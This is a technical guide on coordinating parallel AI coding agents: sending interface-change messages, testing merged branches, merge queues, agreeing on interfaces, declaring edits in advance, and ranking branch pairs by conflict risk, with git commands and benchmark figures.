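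An experiment in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) supports this explanation. One change renamed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents. A second agent had to add up invoices. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs when warned only that a teammate might be editing the file, as it did with no warning. It succeeded in all 15 when told the new field name and unit before starting. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in 3 of 5. Muku also told the successful agents the merge order and when to use the new field, so the wording of the message may not explain the whole difference.

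Newer models still have trouble with messages they write themselves. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents usually discussed the right subject, but read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

It is therefore more reliable for the developer or a script to send the message, once the change is committed. For the rounding fix, it could be:

```
fix-rounding renames round_price(amount) to
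round_cents(amount, currency). The currency is now required.
The result is an integer number of cents, not dollars.
Use the new form. Don't edit pricing.py yourself.
The change is in: git diff origin/main...fix-rounding
```

The last line works in any worktree, but an agent in a separate clone has to fetch the branch first. Without the line about `pricing.py`, the agent might also edit the function, as some agents did in STALE.

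### Testing the combined code

A temporary worktree can hold all the finished branches together:

```
cd ~/shop
git fetch origin
git worktree add --detach ../shop-combined origin/main
cd ../shop-combined
git merge --no-edit fix-rounding
git merge --no-edit discount-codes
git merge --no-edit product-search
scripts/setup-worktree true
```

The last command runs the full test suite, and removing the worktree afterwards discards the merges.

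It makes sense to run the type checker and start the program before running the slower tests. In 72% of the cases where GPT-5.5's equal agents failed on CooperBench, no tests could run because the final code didn't apply or broke an import. A quick check would have caught most of these failures.

Migrations need their own check, on a copy of the existing data:

```
createdb --template=shop_template shop_upgrade
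DATABASE_URL=postgres://localhost/shop_upgrade scripts/migrate
```

This finds the error if the rounding migration runs before the search migration. In the other order, both migrations succeed, so the developer also has to start the shop on the upgraded database and search for a product.

If a test fails on the combined code, running it on the branch it came from usually shows whether that branch is broken. If the test passes there, something in another branch probably causes the failure, and repeating the test after each merge shows which one.

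With five branches, testing every pair takes ten runs of the test suite, while testing all five together takes one. The combined test can also find failures that need three changes at once, which no pair would show. But a failure in the combined test takes longer to trace, and the result becomes outdated when any branch changes.

The tests need to cover how the tasks interact. When Mediratta and colleagues let a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent debug its work with the benchmark's own tests, which check both tasks together, its success rate on the dependent pairs rose from 86% to 100%. Those tests reveal part of the answer, and developers seldom have such complete tests. Still, a few tests that use two features together are probably more useful than many more tests of each feature alone.

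### How a merge queue works

A merge queue tests each change together with the changes ahead of it and merges it if the tests pass. Without one, a developer may have to update a branch and test it again every time another branch is merged into main first. GitHub introduced its merge queue to automate that work.

Suppose the rounding fix (A), the discount codes (B) and the product search (C) enter a queue in that order. GitLab's *Merge trains* describes what happens if B fails. The service starts all three test runs at once:

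| Test run | Code tested | After B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | main + A | continues, and A merges if it passes |
| B | main + A + B | B leaves the queue |
| C | main + A + B + C | stops, then starts again as main + A + C |

C has to start again because its first run included B's code. If the tests take 20 minutes and B fails at the end of its run, A merges after 20 minutes and C after 40. Testing the three one at a time would take 60 minutes.

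Each failure in a merge queue restarts the tests for every change behind it. If one change in ten fails, a change with five others ahead of it avoids a restart 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Tests that fail at random also cause restarts, so it is best to fix them before turning on a queue. According to GitLab, removing a change by hand or merging one immediately also restarts test runs.

GitHub's merge queue works in much the same way. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, it builds a temporary branch from the latest main, the new pull request and those ahead of it. It removes a pull request if the tests fail or take too long, or if the pull request has a conflict with main that can't be resolved. A developer working alone may not have access to the queue, because GitHub offers it only for public repositories owned by an organization and private ones on its Enterprise Cloud plan, according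 to *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*. The temporary worktree described above can do the same job for a few branches.

A queue can find only failures that the tests cover, so the cache and the sale function would both pass through it if no test reads a price before and after a sale. It also tests only finished work, so an agent that has spent two hours using an old interface doesn't learn of the change until its branch reaches the queue.

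### Agreeing on interfaces before work starts

An interface is the information needed to use a function or a table from other code: its name, its inputs and what it returns. If two tasks share an interface, the developer can settle it before either agent starts. The safest way is to commit the new interface to main, even if the function behind it does little yet, much as CAID's manager does with empty functions. Both agents can then test against it. This takes a short extra task, and it only works if the developer knows in advance that the tasks will share the interface.

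Sometimes a task can avoid breaking the old interface at all. The rounding agent could keep `round_price` as a second name for the new function until the search branch is merged. For the migrations:

1. The rounding branch adds `price_cents` but keeps `price`, and its code updates both columns.
2. The search branch merges with its index on `price`, which still works.
3. A later task moves the search to `price_cents`, adds an index there and deletes `price`.

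Xia and colleagues describe two real Django changes that worked together because one changed how callers could use a function but kept the old way valid. For the shop, this approach adds a third task and a period in which every price change has to update two columns.

An agreement helps only if later agents follow it. Du and colleagues tested whether teams of new GPT-5.6 Terra agents did better with working rules from earlier teams, many of them about reviews and test evidence. The new teams passed 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the harness also enforced them. The advantage of enforcement over text alone is uncertain (95% interval: 0.7 to 15.6 points). The shop could enforce one such rule simply by requiring approval for any change to `pricing.py`.

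### Declaring changes before editing

*Claim Plane*, a July 2026 design, tries to prevent conflicts by checking each agent's intentions before it edits anything:

1. The agent, or a model that plans for it, declares its starting commit, the files or lines it will change, those it may have to change, and the code it relies on.
2. A control program compares this with the declarations of agents already at work. If the planned changes overlap, one agent has to wait.
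3. When an agent wants to make one of its possible changes, the program checks again whether another agent has claimed that code.
4. The program blocks any change that the agent didn't declare.

The first trial covered only six pairs of tasks. In August, Nikolaev, who designed the system, published a follow-up to *Claim Plane* with 30 pairs from *CooperBench* and 360 runs. The strict version reserved everything an agent might change, and the selective version reserved only what the agent would definitely change.

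| | Both features work | Runs in sequence | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no declarations | 23.3% | 0% | 134 s |
| Strict declarations | 50.0% | 96.7% | 188 s |
| Selective declarations | 22.2% | 40.0% | 172 s |
| Always one after the other | 50.0% | 100% | 181 s |

Strict declarations doubled the success rate by making nearly every pair run in sequence. Running every pair in sequence without declarations worked just as well, took slightly less time and cost about a quarter as much once planning is included. The selective version allowed more parallel work but stopped 46 of its 90 runs because the agent tried an undeclared change. In 45 of those, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong lines.

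The tasks came from libraries in which Du and colleagues later found flawed pairs, so all four success rates may be too low. The comparison between the rows is more useful, and suggests that declaring whole files is more practical than declaring lines. It also supports the earlier advice to list each task's expected files and run overlapping tasks in sequence.

Agents may also duplicate each other's work even when they declare their tasks. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes a system in which agents reserve tasks through records stored in Git. With reservations alone, agents still rediscovered what others had found. Adding shared records of the work prevented this.

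### Choosing which pairs to test first

If the full test suite takes hours, or the combined code fails and nobody knows why, the developer may have to test pairs of branches in some order. The best of the conflict-predicting models from Subramanian and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used 12 facts about each pair, such as how old the branches were, how much main had changed since they started, and which files both had changed. They tested it on 497 pairs from projects it hadn't seen, of which 117 had textual conflicts:

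| Pairs checked, riskiest first | Conflicts found | Checked pairs with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5% | 76% |
| 20% | 57.3% | 67% |
| 33% | 82.9% | 58% |
| 50% | 96.6% | 45% |

A much simpler rule did nearly as well at ranking pairs. It asks whether both branches contain changes to the same file since their merge base, including changes that came from main. This rule alone flagged 94.9% of the conflicts. In Bash, the following commands list those files for two branches:

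```
base=$(git merge-base fix-rounding product-search)
comm -12 <(git diff --name-only "$base" fix-rounding | sort) \
         <(git diff --name-only "$base" product-search | sort)
```

These results cover only textual conflicts, which trial merges already find. Subramanian and colleagues suggest ranking pairs when the check takes a lot of time or compute, as a full test run can, but they didn't test whether their ranking finds build or semantic conflicts. The ranking could easily miss some, because one agent can rename a function in `pricing.py` while another calls it by its old name from a new file.

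For these failures, it seems better to start with pairs in which one branch changes a function that the other uses. The first command below lists Python functions that the rounding branch renamed, removed or gave different arguments, and the second looks for new uses of one of them in the search branch:

```
git diff "$base" fix-rounding -- '*.py' | grep -E '^-[[:space:]]*(async )?def '
git diff "$base" product-search | grep -E '^\+.*round_price'
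```

If the second command prints anything, that pair should go first. The search wouldn't find the cache problem, because `start_sale` never calls a function that A changed. To catch that kind of conflict, the developer can also look for branches that read or write the same data, such as the price table.
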